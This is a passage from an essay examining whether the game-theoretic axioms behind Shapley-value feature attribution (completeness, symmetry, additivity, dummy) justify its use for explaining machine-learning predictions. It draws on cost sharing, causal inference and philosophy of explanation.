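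In the "secret holder" game, the first feature (the secret holder) is worth nothing alone. The second and third are worth 7, separately or together, and any group that contains the first feature and at least one other is worth 10. The Shapley values are 2, 4 and 4. This is a defensible way to divide money, because the second and third could earn 7 without the first. But several papers select features by ranking them by Shapley value and keeping the top few. An analyst who keeps two features this way chooses the second and third, which are worth 7 together, although the first feature and either of the others would be worth 10.

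Fryer and colleagues attribute the problem partly to completeness, which requires the shares to add up to the worth of the full set of features, while feature selection looks for the best subset. If the measure of worth penalises complexity, the full set can be worth less than a smaller one. They add that completeness and additivity together make each share an average over all subsets, including many that nobody would choose.

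Both examples are about choosing features, and only part of the criticism applies to explaining a single prediction. Explaining a prediction doesn't involve looking for the best subset, because the model and its output are already given. A group of features with a higher output is not a better explanation, so the objection about dividing the wrong total doesn't apply.

The taxi example carries over to a model that returns the largest of three numbers. At the input $(3, 7, 10)$ with a baseline of zero, Baseline Shapley again gives 1, 3 and 6, although the output stays at 10 if the first two features are set to zero. These shares would mislead a user who wants to know which features the output currently depends on. As with max pooling, they are more useful to someone who wants to know what the output would be without the largest number.

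The first two features get their shares because the Shapley value gives equal weight to every order of joining, including those in which the third feature joins last. Symmetry is the axiom that requires these equal weights. Completeness and additivity do not force this result, since integrated gradients satisfies both and gives 0, 0 and 10.

Another experiment by Fryer and colleagues shows how much depends on the value function. The quantity to predict is the sum of three features plus some noise, and a fourth feature is a separate noisy copy of the same sum. Anyone who has the first three can ignore the fourth. But the fourth predicts the outcome better by itself than any one of the others does, which raises its average:

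| Measure | Noisy copy | Each of the three original features |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value of variance explained | 0.26 | 0.16 |
| Average size of SHAP attributions | 1.4 | 1.1 |
| SAGE | 1 | 4 |

SAGE applies the Shapley value to a model's prediction error. It ranks the features correctly here, but in a simulation of the secret-holder game it ranked the secret holder last, as SHAP did. Again, an analyst cannot use the axioms to decide which set of Shapley values to trust. Fryer and colleagues warn that presenting the axioms as "favourable and fair" may encourage "magical thinking".

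These examples don't count against completeness for users who want to account for the difference between two outputs, but they give other users no reason to want completeness.

### Who counts as a player

All the axioms assume that somebody has already listed the players. In cost sharing this is rarely a problem, because the people who will pay are known before anyone calculates their shares. Kumar and colleagues point out that an analyst explaining a prediction has to decide which features to count, and that adding a redundant one can change every feature's share.

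Suppose that features A and B together are worth 6 and that neither is worth anything alone, so each gets 3. The analyst then adds C, an exact copy of B, and uses the conditional option, under which knowing C gives the same information as knowing B. A adds 6 whenever B or C has joined before it, which happens in four of the six orders. B adds 6 only in the order A, B, C, and C only in the order A, C, B. The shares become 4 for A and 1 each for B and C, so B and C together get 2, less than the 3 that B got before C was added.

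The effect grows with the number of copies. If the analyst lists nine copies of B, A gets 5.4 and each copy gets about 0.07, although the data contain no new information. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are often nearly the same colour, so dividing one region into many pixels can have a similar effect.

The duplicates change A's share because A and B interact. If each were worth 3 regardless of the other, A would keep its 3 and the two copies would get 1.5 each. With a baseline instead of the conditional option, the result depends on how the model uses the copies. Suppose A is 2, both copies are 3 and the baseline is zero. A's share stays at 3 if the model multiplies A by the average of the copies, but the shares are again 4, 1 and 1 if it multiplies A by the larger of the copies.

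Integrated gradients gives A the same share of 3 in either case, because the copies rise together along the straight line and act as one feature. Cost-sharing methods differ in the same way. In the congested service that cost $Q^3$, the Shapley value charged 10 to a user who demanded 1 unit and 17 to one who demanded 2. If the larger user splits into two users with 1 unit each, all three pay 9, so the small user's bill falls although total demand has not changed. The Aumann-Shapley method charges the small user 9 both before and after the split. People can therefore exploit the choice of players in cost sharing too, but a department has to reorganise itself to do so, while an analyst only has to add a column.

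Kumar and colleagues worry that this makes audits inconsistent. If B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless-looking one that always matches it, two audits of effectively the same model will give B different attributions, depending on whether C is included. In the example above, including C cuts B's attribution from 3 to 1. The axioms allow this because each applies only once the list of players is fixed.

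Features also differ from taxi passengers, any of whom can ride without the others, because a feature cannot always be absent on its own. Kumar and colleagues describe a dataset in which an analyst has added a third feature equal to the product of the first two. To treat the third feature as absent, the interventional calculation keeps the first two at their actual values and draws the third from other rows. This almost always produces an impossible input, because the third value no longer equals the product of the first two.

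### Additivity and features that interact

In 1957, Luce and Raiffa doubted that a player should value two games together at the sum of their separate values, as the additivity axiom requires. Kumar and colleagues raise a similar objection about models, and quote the game theorists Osborne and Rubinstein, who call additivity "not nearly so innocent as the other two" axioms in their textbook.

Kumar and colleagues also consider what happens without additivity. A rule that gives nothing to dummy features and divides the total equally among the others satisfies completeness, dummy and symmetry. For the model $100x_1 + x_2$, with both features rising from 0 to 1, this rule gives each feature 50.5. Additivity excludes this answer and leads to 100 and 1. Kumar and colleagues concede that for additive models the axiom seems necessary for the shares to mean anything.

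They object to how the Shapley value treats models in which features interact. If a model multiplies independent features that each average zero, its average output is zero unless every feature is present, so the Shapley value gives all of them equal shares whatever their values. For example, at the input $(100,\ 0.01)$, the output of $x_1x_2$ is 1 and each feature gets one half. Yet raising $x_2$ by 0.01 doubles the output, while raising $x_1$ by 0.01 changes it by only 0.0001. They argue that, for anyone who wants to know which change would have the largest effect, the Shapley value is as uninformative here as equal division was for the linear model.

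That is right about the shares, but they don't depend on additivity. Only the full group has worth in this game, so completeness and symmetry already require equal shares, and the alternative rule without additivity would give the same answer. The example is better evidence that a share of the total is the wrong number for a user interested in the effects of small changes.

Rejecting additivity doesn't rule out the Shapley value either, since Young derived it without that axiom. Fryer and colleagues mention that Roger Myerson's axiom of balanced contributions can also replace dummy, symmetry and additivity. It requires any two players to gain equally from each other's presence. In the example with shares of 11 and 3, feature 1 would get 8 without feature 2, so it gains 3. Feature 2 would get nothing without feature 1, so it also gains 3.

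Myerson presented equal gains for two people who work together as a principle of fairness, and it is recognisable as one. A feature gains nothing from a larger attribution, so the principle needs some other defence when applied to models. Additivity is easier to defend because a user can reasonably want, for reasons unrelated to fairness, the attributions for a model that averages several networks to be the average of their separate attributions.

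The cost of additivity appears when a model combines separate and joint effects. Consider two models at the input $(1, 1, 1)$, with independent features that average zero:

$$f_1 = x_1 + x_2 + x_3, \qquad f_2 = x_1 + 2x_2x_3.$$

Both outputs are 3. In $f_2$, additivity separates the two terms, and symmetry divides the 2 units from the product equally. All three features therefore get 1 in both models, so the attributions don't show that raising $x_2$ from 1 to 2 adds 1 to the output of $f_1$ but 2 to the output of $f_2$.

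### Measuring what the shares leave out

*Shapley Residuals* (Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues, 2021) starts from these two models. It keeps the Shapley value and proposes a second number to warn users when a share hides interactions.

Their method treats each group of features as a corner of a cube. An edge connects two corners if one feature's arrival turns the first group into the second, and the change in worth is written on the edge. To examine feature $i$, the method keeps the changes on its edges and puts zero on all the others. If the feature adds the same amount to every group, some value function $v_i$ produces exactly this pattern of changes. If not, the method finds the value function that comes closest by least squares:

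$$\nabla_i v = \nabla v_i + r_i.$$

Here $\nabla_i v$ is the pattern of changes for feature $i$, $\nabla v_i$ is the closest pattern that a value function can produce, and the Shapley residual $r_i$ is the difference between them. Feature $i$'s Shapley value is the value of $v_i$ for the full group, with its value for the empty group set to zero. A residual of zero means the feature doesn't interact with any other, so its Shapley value fully describes what it adds.

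In $f_2$, feature $x_1$ always adds 1 and has a residual of zero. Feature $x_2$ adds 2 if $x_3$ is present and 0 if it is absent. Its share is the average, 1, and its residual is half as long as the pattern of changes. All the residuals in $f_1$ are zero, so the residuals distinguish the two models, which the shares could not do.

The more worrying cases are those in which the shares are zero. Kumar and colleagues describe an admissions model that uses only gender $g$ and department $d$:

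$$f(g, d) = g + d - 2gd.$$

Gender is $-1$ for men and 1 for everyone else, the two departments are $-1$ and 1, and the college admits an applicant if the output is positive. An applicant who isn't a man and applies to department 1 gets an output of $1 + 1 - 2 = 0$ and is rejected. If both features average zero and are independent, the average output is also zero. Gender adds 1 if it joins first and $-1$ if it joins second, so its share is zero, and so is the department's. But a man applying to the same department would get an output of 2 and be admitted.

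The attribution satisfies all four axioms and gives gender zero, although gender decided the outcome. This contradicts Štrumbelj and Kononenko's claim that the axioms make every effect of a feature visible. The residuals are not zero, so an auditor who saw them would at least know that the shares leave something out.

A similar cancellation occurred in a model trained on real data. Kumar and colleagues used a small decision tree to predict from the light level and the hour whether an office was occupied. At hour 10 and a light level of 320, the predicted probabilities were:

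| | Hour absent | Hour present |
|---|---|---|
| Light absent | 0.24 | 0.25 |
| Light present | 0.40 | 0.01 |

The light level raises the probability by 0.16 if the hour is absent and lowers it by 0.24 if the hour is present. Its Shapley value is only −0.04, so a user could easily conclude, mistakenly, that the light level is unimportant.

A residual reflects interactions in the model when the value function is interventional, but it can also come from correlations in the data when the value function is conditional. For the model $x_1 + 3x_2$ at $(1, 1)$, where both features have mean zero and variance 1 and their correlation is $\alpha$, the conditional shares are $1 + \alpha$ and $3 - \alpha$. The residuals grow in proportion to $\alpha$, although the model contains no interactions.

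Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that their exact calculation is practical only for up to 20 or 30 features, which excludes images unless the analyst groups the pixels. They also acknowledge that they had not tested whether people make better decisions with residuals, and that users may misread residuals as they misread Shapley values. Still, residuals offer a sensible way to keep additivity, because they indicate how much is omitted when the shares are used as a summary.

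### Symmetry between a cause and its effect

Symmetry looks harmless unless there is a reason to favour one feature over another, and Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) argue in *Asymmetric Shapley values* that there sometimes is. They use the conditional option, under which two features that carry the same information are interchangeable. If two such features are each worth 6 alone and worth 6 together, each gets 3 under symmetry. But if the first is known to cause the second, an analyst might want to give all the credit to the cause.

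Their solution is to give up equal weights for the orders of joining. An asymmetric Shapley value can use any set of weights:

$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{players up to and including } i) - v(\text{players before } i)\bigr],$$

where $\pi$ is an order of joining and the weights $w(\pi)$ add up to 1. These are the random-order rules that Friedman and Moulin had studied in cost sharing. They satisfy completeness, linearity and dummy, but in general not symmetry.

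To credit root causes, an analyst allows only orders in which causes join before their effects, and weights those orders equally. The shares in the example are then 6 for the cause and 0 for the effect. To credit immediate causes instead, the analyst allows only orders in which effects join first, and the shares become 0 and 6. The three remaining axioms permit both answers and every split in between.

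Frye and colleagues tried this on a neural network that predicts from census data whether a person earns more than $50,000. They required age, sex, native country and race to join before the other eight features, such as education and marital status. Sex had a fairly small share under the ordinary Shapley value but the largest share under the asymmetric one. The result is informative because sex helps to predict marital status, occupation and working hours, which the network also uses, but it doesn't show that the network relies on the recorded sex more than on any other input.

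They also used orders in which effects come first to look for discrimination. In two synthetic college admissions datasets, about 62 to 64% of men and 36 to 38% of women were admitted. In the first, the whole difference arose because men and women applied to different departments. In the second, the college also favoured applicants with referrals, which were more common among men and missing from the data. Ordinary Shapley values gave gender a nonzero share in both cases. When department always joined before gender, gender's share vanished in the first case but not in the second. In these examples, dropping symmetry lets an auditor separate discrimination from the effect of department choice, which ordinary Shapley values cannot do, provided that the auditor accepts choice of department as a legitimate influence.

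Frye and colleagues used brain recordings to show that the asymmetric shares can be checked against a network's accuracy. The network had to recognise seizures from 178 successive measurements, which were added in time order to calculate the shares. The shares up to any point should then sum to the accuracy gained from the recording so far. They trained a separate network for each point and found a close match. After the first 25 measurements, the shares fell by a factor of about 100 because later measurements added little information. The early measurements aren't special, since each recording is an arbitrary second of brain activity, and reversing the order would presumably move the credit to the end.

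*Causal Shapley Values* (2020), by Heskes and colleagues, gives the best reply in defence of symmetry. In one of its examples, two features have shares of about −¼ each. If the analyst adds a causal link of zero strength from the first to the second, the asymmetric shares change to about 0 and −½. The first feature still has no effect on the second, so only the order in which the analyst adds the features has changed.

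Heskes and colleagues therefore keep symmetry and put the causal knowledge into the value function. They calculate a group's worth from what the model would predict if somebody set the group's features by hand, including any effects on other features. Suppose the first feature fully determines the second and the model uses only the first. Setting the second by hand doesn't change the prediction, so the two features are no longer interchangeable, and symmetry permits shares of 6 and 0.

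If the model uses only the second feature, this method gives each feature 3, because setting either one produces the full effect. According to the online review *Shapley Explanations*, Wang, Wiens and Lundberg found such a split counter-intuitive in 2021 and proposed giving credit to the links between features instead. Changing the value function thus settles some of the disagreement over symmetry, but not whether a cause should share credit with the effect it works through.

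Dropping symmetry also solves the duplicate problem less well than its supporters hoped. Kumar and colleagues say that if C in the earlier example were a known effect of B, the asymmetric shares of A and B would be the same with or without C. This is wrong when the permitted orders have equal weights. B joins before C in three orders: A, B, C; B, A, C; and B, C, A. Averaging over these gives A 4, B 2 and C 0, but without C, A and B would get 3 each. To restore those shares, the analyst would have to choose weights that make A and B equally likely to join first.

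Both approaches need information that the model doesn't contain. The software package *shapr* (2025) offers both and requires users to specify at least part of the causal order. For causal Shapley values, users must also specify which groups of features have hidden common causes. Frye and colleagues warn that incorrect causal assumptions would cancel the benefits and ask for a domain expert to verify those assumptions.

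Symmetry is therefore a reasonable default for a user who wants to know only how the model responds to its inputs. If the user also wants to know how the features affect one another, equal roles in the value function are not enough to justify equal shares. Equal treatment of people has value in itself, so dividing a cost unequally among them needs a justification. Equal treatment of a cause and its effect has no such value, so the analyst has to justify the division only to the people who will read the attribution.

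### Dummy and the problem of proxies

The dummy axiom has survived these criticisms better than the other axioms. The asymmetric methods keep it, and so does the alternative rule that Kumar and colleagues use to question additivity. It is appealing in explanation because a nonzero attribution to a feature the model never uses wrongly suggests that the model uses it.

This reason supports only the version of the axiom that applies to the model. The conditional option violated that version when it gave 11.25 to an unused feature. Some researchers welcome such attributions. Kumar and colleagues cite work by Adler and others on auditing models for indirect influence, which aims to detect when one feature stands in for another. The classic case is a bank that doesn't record race but refuses loans in certain neighbourhoods.

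Suppose a loan model uses postcode and ignores race, though the two are closely related. The dummy axiom gives race zero and leaves the credit with postcode. This correctly describes the inputs, but an auditor could have learned it from the input list. The auditor can't tell from the zero whether the model treats applicants of different races differently through their postcodes.

The conditional option would give race a share, but it would also give one to any other feature related to postcode, including harmless ones. A nonzero share is therefore a reason to investigate a possible proxy, but it gives little evidence of how the proxy works.

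Statisticians had the same dispute about linear regression. *Shapley Explanations* recounts that Feldman proposed weighting the orders in which variables are added so that unused variables get zero, in 2005. Grömping replied in 2007 that whether unused variables should get zero depends on the purpose of the analysis. The review illustrates this with two questions from a loan applicant. "What if I resubmit my application with a higher income?" is about the model, while "What if I earn more?" is about the world, where a higher income might also increase her savings. If the model uses savings but not income, resubmitting with a higher income changes nothing, but earning more may improve her chances.

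Dummy guarantees that an unused feature gets zero attribution, but a feature with zero attribution may still be used, as the admissions model showed. A developer can exploit this to make a discriminatory model look fair. Kumar and colleagues describe work by Slack and others, who built models that discriminate on realistic inputs but behave differently on the unrealistic combinations that KernelSHAP creates, so the resulting attributions hide the discrimination.

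Fryer and colleagues mention a stricter axiom from game theory that gives zero to every player who isn't essential. If "essential" means that the output would change without the feature, this axiom would remove the shares of 1 and 3 in the taxi example. But it would also give zero to both features when each can produce the output alone, which is the failure that Štrumbelj and Kononenko set out to correct.

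## Is it a category mistake? Claims, causes and bookkeeping

A more general objection would stand even if no single axiom ever misled anyone. It has two premises and a conclusion:

1. In cost sharing, the axioms have authority because the people who receive the shares have claims and have to pay.
2. The features of a model have no claims and pay nothing.
3. Therefore the authority that the axioms have in cost sharing does not carry over to attributions.

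On this view, justifying an attribution as fair to the features is a category mistake, a term the philosopher Gilbert Ryle made famous in *The Concept of Mind* (1949). In his best-known example, a visitor to Oxford sees the colleges, libraries and laboratories and then asks where the University is. The visitor thinks the University is another building, when it is the way the colleges and the rest are organised. Someone who says that a method gives every pixel its due similarly treats pixels as claimants.

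Kumar and colleagues argue along these lines without using Ryle's term. They say the game-theoretic problem does not match the purposes for which people use its solution. Other critics object to the word "explanation" rather than to the talk of fairness. *Put it to the Test* (Boge and Mosig, 2025) cites three philosophers, Páez, Krishnan and Buijsman, who hold that explanations consist of claims and that the outputs of these methods are nothing like claims. This is also an objection about kinds of thing, but it would apply to a list of numbers from any formula, whether or not the formula satisfies fairness axioms.

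The three-step argument is valid, and few people would dispute its second premise. But it removes only one justification for the axioms and leaves open whether they have another. The dummy axiom, for instance, also guards against misreading a model, and that reason for adopting it applies even if there are no claimants. Critics would therefore need a further argument to show that attributions explain nothing, while defenders who give up the fairness justification would have to support the axioms on other grounds.

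### When the shares do go to people

Some authors still rely on the normative meaning of the axioms. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* extends the axioms to models with several outputs and describes this as "preserving their normative interpretation". It proves that the only method that satisfies the extended axioms is to calculate ordinary Shapley values for each output separately. Its test case is a model that predicts a person's age, sex and metabolic risk from 75 measurements, most of them from blood samples. Under the axioms, the attributions for age cannot depend on the model's output for risk.

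The paper's reasons for the individual axioms have little to do with fairness. Dummy, for instance, excludes spurious attributions, and additivity keeps the results consistent when games are added together. Among people, fairness might even count against the division that the axioms give. Suppose a baker and a cook with interchangeable roles together produce 10 kilos of flour and 10 litres of oil. The axioms give each half of the flour and half of the oil. But if the baker wants only flour and the cook only oil, both would rather the baker took all the flour and the cook all the oil, and nobody would call that division unfair. Features have no preferences, so dividing each output separately is easier to justify among features than among people. The paper notes that game theorists usually bring in preferences when there are several kinds of payoff, and that its own approach deliberately leaves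 them out.

Somebody does have a claim in *Strategyproof Explainable AI* (Norman, 2022), which imagines firms whose algorithms impose costs on the public, such as pricing algorithms that learn to keep prices high. A regulator recovers these costs by taxing the features that the algorithms use, charging each firm the Shapley value of the features it wanted. A firm can object to a tax, so the second premise of the category objection fails here. Norman himself defends the Shapley value on the basis of incentives. Using results by Moulin and Shenker, he argues that no group of firms can gain by misreporting what the features are worth to them, provided that a feature never adds more cost to a larger set of features than to a smaller one. His model assumes that the regulator knows the cost function, which a firm might distort by disguising its algorithm.

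Amri-Jouidel, Kemel and Mussard (2026), in *Shapley meets Rawls*, treat groups of people as the players. A group's worth can be the rate at which a classifier accepts its members, divided by a baseline rate. Suppose a classifier accepts 30% of men and 10% of women, the two groups are equally large, and the baseline is 20%. Men alone are then worth 1.5, women alone 0.5, and both together 1. Men add 1.5 if they join first and 0.5 if they join second, so their share is the average, 1. Women add 0.5 if they join first and subtract 0.5 if they join second, so their share is 0. The difference between the shares always equals the difference between the groups' separate worths, so the shares are equal exactly when the classifier accepts men and women at the same rate.

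These players are people and can be treated unfairly, but satisfying the Shapley axioms does not guarantee fair treatment. Shares of 1 and 0 satisfy all the axioms. The judgement that unequal acceptance rates are unfair comes from a separate criterion, and Amri-Jouidel and colleagues say that choosing among such criteria is a matter of ethical values. Their equivalence also holds for rules that violate the dummy axiom.

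### Causes that work together

An older argument against dividing an outcome is about causes, and it would apply whether or not anyone had a claim. The geneticist Richard Lewontin made it in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974), against biologists who used the analysis of variance, a statistical technique, to say how much of a trait is due to genes and how much to the environment. He compares two ways of building a wall. If two people lay bricks, one can count how many each laid. If one lays the bricks and the other mixes the mortar, measuring the amounts of brick and mortar will not show how much of the wall each person built. An organism likewise needs both genes and an environment, and the effect of each depends on the other.

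Some joint causes can be separated. In *Apportioning causal responsibility*, the philosopher Elliott Sober (1988) gives the example of a particle that accelerates under both gravity and electricity. We can calculate the force due to its mass from one law and the force due to its charge from another, and the two forces add up, so it makes sense to ask which contributed more. For a corn plant, no law gives the height its genes would produce by themselves, so we can't add the soil's effect to it.

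The earlier example, $x_1x_2 + 4x_1$ at the input $(2, 3)$, contains both kinds of case. The 8 units from $4x_1$ depend on feature 1 alone, like a force with its own law. The 6 units from $x_1x_2$ are the area of a rectangle 2 units wide and 3 units high, and it makes little sense to ask how many of them come from the width. Setting either side to zero removes the whole area, so by that test each feature is responsible for all 6 units, and the two add up to 12. The attribution of 11 to feature 1 and 3 to feature 2 combines the 8 units, which have a clear source in the model, with a decision to split the other 6 equally.

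That decision has some justification, because the features have interchangeable roles and any other split would need a reason to favour one of them. But the lack of such a reason doesn't show that each feature produced 3 units. Two departments with a joint cost of 6 have to settle who pays it, whereas a user can report 6 units of output as a joint effect without dividing them. The more of a network's output comes from interactions, the more of its attribution depends on such decisions.

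Northcott (2006), in *Causal efficacy and the analysis of variance*, reports wide agreement that it makes no sense to give genes or environment particular credit for a trait in a single organism, although one of them may be responsible for more of the variation in a population. Similarly, in a collection of rectangles with widths between 1.9 and 2.1 and heights between 1 and 5, height accounts for nearly all the differences in area, but in another collection width could. According to Northcott, Lewontin was criticizing the use of such figures to justify interventions. If height varies little in a collection, it explains little of the variation in area, yet doubling one rectangle's height would still double its area.

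Philosophers have not settled whether causes contribute in degrees. In *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, Oftedal (2005) traces the disagreement between Lewontin and his critic Neven Sesardic to different concepts of genetic causation. In *How Much Did Each of the Authors of This Paper Causally Contribute*, Baron, Beebee and colleagues (2025) cite several philosophers who think that causal contribution comes in degrees. The claim that dividing a joint effect is always meaningless is therefore too strong. But the argument does show that someone who reports shares of 3 and 3 needs to explain what those shares measure.

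Unlike a biologist, who cannot grow the same plant twice in different soils, anyone with access to a model can run it again on a changed input. Watson (2022), in *Conceptual challenges for interpretable machine learning*, notes that this removes the usual obstacles to finding out what causes what, as long as the model is fixed and deterministic and takes little compute to run. For the rectangle, a user can look at all four combinations of present and absent features, and the shares add no information. With 10,000 pixels, nobody could read the full list of combinations, so it is reasonable to want a summary.

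### Rules for keeping accounts

One defence of the axioms rejects the first premise of the category objection. If the main axioms are structural invariances, as Moulin remarked, their authority never came from anyone's claims. Sun and Sundararajan likewise call additivity a kind of "procedural invariance". Requiring the result to stay the same when an analyst splits up a system or changes the units makes as much sense for a neural network as for a telephone bill.

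The defence works for these axioms but not for the whole list. Completeness came from the need to cover a bill. Sun and Sundararajan mention that the dummy axiom is the foundation of a theory of responsibility in cost sharing that says nobody should subsidise anyone else. One can find another reason to use dummy in explanations, but then that reason supports the axiom and its history as an invariance does not.

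An attribution method can also satisfy every invariance axiom without providing any information about the model. A method that assigns zero to every feature, whatever the model and input, satisfies them all, as well as the dummy axiom. Only completeness rules this method out, and completeness is not an invariance. The first defence therefore explains why an attribution should be consistent, but gives no reason to treat it as an explanation.

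The next defence takes up Sundararajan and Najmi's point that an attribution forces a linear form on the model. On this view, the attribution is a summary, and the axioms keep it orderly by preserving linear structure. Sun and Sundararajan present this as a matter of parsimony. A user who knows that the model is not linear can still find a short list of numbers helpful.

A useful summary also has to be accurate, and the axioms do not make it so. Take the model $x_1x_2x_3$ at the input $(1, 1, 1)$ with a baseline of zero. The Shapley value gives each feature ⅓. An alternative summary starts at −¼ and adds ¼ for every feature that is present:

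| Features present | Model | Shapley summary | Alternative summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | −¼ |
| Any one | 0 | ⅓ | 0 |
| Any two | 0 | ⅔ | ¼ |
| All three | 1 | 1 | ½ |

Over the eight possible combinations of features, the squared errors add up to about 1.67 for the Shapley summary and 0.5 for the alternative, the lowest total any linear summary can reach. The alternative is the best linear fit to all the combinations. This method satisfies dummy, symmetry and additivity but violates completeness, because its three shares add up to only ¾.

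Whether the alternative is better depends on what the user wants to do with it. It gets the actual output wrong, which many users would find strange in an explanation of that output. The Shapley summary is exact when all the features are present and when none are, but it can be far off in between. A user who relies on it to guess the output with one feature missing would guess ⅔, when the model returns 0. A summary known to be accurate can be justified as an explanation because it tells the user something true about the model. But checking its accuracy requires comparing it with the model's outputs, since a proof that it satisfies the axioms doesn't show that it is accurate.

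### Adding up small changes

The best reply to Lewontin is that path methods such as integrated gradients add up the effects of many small changes along a path from the baseline to the input, rather than starting with a joint effect and deciding how to split it. Each of these effects is a fact about the model.

Suppose the rectangle's width grows from 0 to 2 and its height from 0 to 3 in ten equal steps. At each step, the effect of width is how much the area would increase if only the width grew, and the effect of height is defined the same way. Over the ten steps, the effects of each side add up to 2.7. The remaining 0.6 of the area arises because both sides grow at once. With a hundred steps, the effects of each side add up to 2.97 and only 0.06 remains. As the steps become smaller, the remainder approaches 0 and each side's total approaches 3.

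Each of these small effects is a counterfactual quantity, the amount the output would change if one feature moved slightly and the others stayed where they are. Anyone can check it by running the model. The shares of 3 and 3 now seem to be sums of causal effects, with no need to appeal to symmetry or any other idea of equal treatment.

But the result depends on the path. If the width grows to 2 before the height starts to grow, it adds nothing to the area, and the height gets all 6. If the width grows steadily while the height starts slowly and speeds up, so that the rectangle measures $2t$ by $3t^2$ as $t$ goes from 0 to 1, the width gets 2 and the height gets 4. These attributions all add up true counterfactual effects and satisfy completeness, so choosing a path amounts to choosing how to divide the joint effect.

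Sometimes the order of events determines how to divide a change among its causes. In the example of the firm that buys a good from abroad, the amount rose from 4 to 5 and the price from 1 to 12. If the exchange rate had stayed at 1, spending would have risen by 56, from 4 to 60. The straight line attributes 6.5 of this increase to the amount and 49.5 to the price. But suppose the firm's records show that the price rose first, while the firm was still buying 4 units. Then the higher price added 44 and the later increase in the amount added 12, so the straight line does not describe what happened.

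A photograph has no such history, so no record can show which path is right. The usual arguments for the straight line are that it treats all features alike and does not depend on their units, but these arguments rely on the axioms again. The network does produce outputs for darkened copies of the photograph, but its training data may have contained nothing like them.

Adding up the effects also hides information. Kumar and colleagues use the single-feature model $f(x) = 2 - (x-1)^2$. As $x$ goes from 0 to 2, the output rises from 1 to 2 and then falls back to 1. The attribution is zero, although the output depends on $x$ nearly everywhere along the way.

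Of the three defences, this one comes closest to justifying the number as an explanation. It specifies what the number consists of, and someone could check every part. But it supports only a statement about a total along a chosen path. A user who wants to know what one particular change to the input would do has to examine that change.

### Which explanation people want

Kumar and colleagues judge attributions by what people want from an explanation, using three motives that the legal scholar Andrew Selbst and the researcher Solon Barocas listed in 2018. People may feel they are owed an explanation of a decision about them as a matter of respect, want to know how to get a different result, or want to judge whether the model's rules are acceptable.

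For the first motive, Kumar and colleagues turn to research on how people explain things to each other. Tim Miller's 2019 review of this research concludes that people ask contrastive questions, meaning they ask why one thing happened rather than another. An attribution can answer such a question because it compares the output with a baseline or average output. Completeness makes the shares account for the whole difference between the two outputs, which gives it a good justification that does not involve fairness.

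However, the comparison has to be one that the user cares about. If a model returns only 0 or 1, its average output may be 0.5, which it never returns. Nobody expects 0.5, so nobody would ask why the model returned 1 rather than 0.5. Merrick and Taly's proposal to let users choose the reference inputs solves this problem, but users then have to make a choice that no axiom settles.

People also leave most causes out of their explanations. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example from the philosopher Peter Lipton, in which a beetle grows long wings if it lives at a certain temperature and has either of two mutations. To explain why its wings are longer than another beetle's, people would rather mention the temperature than a mutation, because long wings require that temperature but neither particular mutation. Kumar and colleagues think this preference is fundamentally at odds with dividing the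 outcome among the three factors.

The conflict looks smaller if the beetle has both mutations. The Shapley value then gives the temperature ⅔ and each mutation ⅙, so the temperature still comes first. If the beetle has only one of the mutations, the temperature and that mutation get ½ each, although Lipton thinks people would still prefer to mention the temperature. The shares therefore match this preference only in some cases, and none of the axioms is about which causes are worth mentioning.

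The second motive is to get a different result. Take the same one-feature model, $2 - (x-1)^2$, and a person with $x = 1$, whose score is 2. If $x$ has mean 0 and variance 1, the average score is 0, so the Shapley value of $x$ is 2. Someone who sees this large positive attribution may try to raise $x$ further, but the score is already at its maximum, so any change in $x$ would lower it. Watson describes SHAP and LIME as approximating a model by a linear function near the input. That description would mislead here, because the model's slope at $x = 1$ is zero while the Shapley value is 2.

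A person who wants a better result needs to know which changes would bring it about. A counterfactual explanation gives them a similar input for which the model produces the desired output. Kumar and colleagues point out that the Shapley value averages the effect of changing one feature by itself with many other effects. The person cannot recover that one effect from the average.

For the third motive, judging the model, they cite studies of how people use these tools at work. Harmanpreet Kaur and others found in 2020 that many data scientists did not understand what a SHAP analysis represents, yet used it to decide whether a model was ready for use. In a company that Samir Passi and Steven Jackson observed for a 2018 study, managers approved of a model because its most important features matched their intuitions. When other features looked wrong, a data scientist told the managers that models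 use "a lot of complex math" to find things people may not understand, an attitude under which no list of features could count against the model.

These studies are better evidence about how people read explanations than about the axioms. The managers might have read a list from any other method in the same way, and Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that many of their criticisms apply to other methods too. Still, if users accept expected results as confirmation and excuse surprising ones, they will not notice when a method misleads them, even if it is proven to be the only method that satisfies the axioms.

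In *Epistemic values in feature importance methods* (2021), Leif Hancox-Li and I. Elizabeth Kumar question the search for properties that every good attribution should have. They draw on feminist epistemology, which studies how people's social situation affects what they know and what they count as knowledge. From this point of view, a fixed list of axioms leaves out who will use the explanation and why they want it. The criticism applies more to the claim that a list of axioms identifies the best explanation for everybody than to modest axioms, such as the one about units.

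### Making an attribution testable

Watson takes a more definite standard from the philosopher James Woodward, who holds that a causal explanation must meet three conditions. It must be at least roughly accurate, imply the actual outcome for the actual values, and correctly state how the outcome would differ if someone changed those values in at least one way. Watson's example is a patient, Jack, whom a model has diagnosed with a rare disease although he has no symptoms. If someone lowers only the heart rate in Jack's data and the model no longer gives the diagnosis, Watson would say that the heart rate is causally responsible for it.

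The attribution of 11 and 3 meets the last two conditions but fails the first. Read as a simple model, it is right when both features are present or both are absent, but wrong, as before, when only one is present. Completeness guarantees a correct answer only for the change that resets every feature at once, and Jack cannot tell from that change whether his heart rate mattered.

Watson also asks what an explanation should be faithful to. Jack may want to know why the model gave the diagnosis, or why he has the disease. If his heart rate is a sign of some hidden process, changing the number in his data would alter the diagnosis, but slowing his heart would not cure him. Watson thinks that supporters of interventional and conditional attributions have been answering these two questions. This plausibly explains much of the dispute, although conditional attributions cannot explain the disease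 itself without additional causal knowledge. Both kinds of attribution satisfy the Shapley axioms equally, so Jack cannot use the axioms to determine which question has been answered.

Boge and Mosig hold explanations of AI systems to the standards of scientific explanation. They use the history of scurvy to show that a good explanation lets people do more than they could with a method that merely works. In 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration of lemons, which worked, but for more than a century the remedy sometimes failed, and nobody knew why until vitamin C was discovered. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper had made the remedy much less effective. The discovery also led to a cheaper and better treatment.

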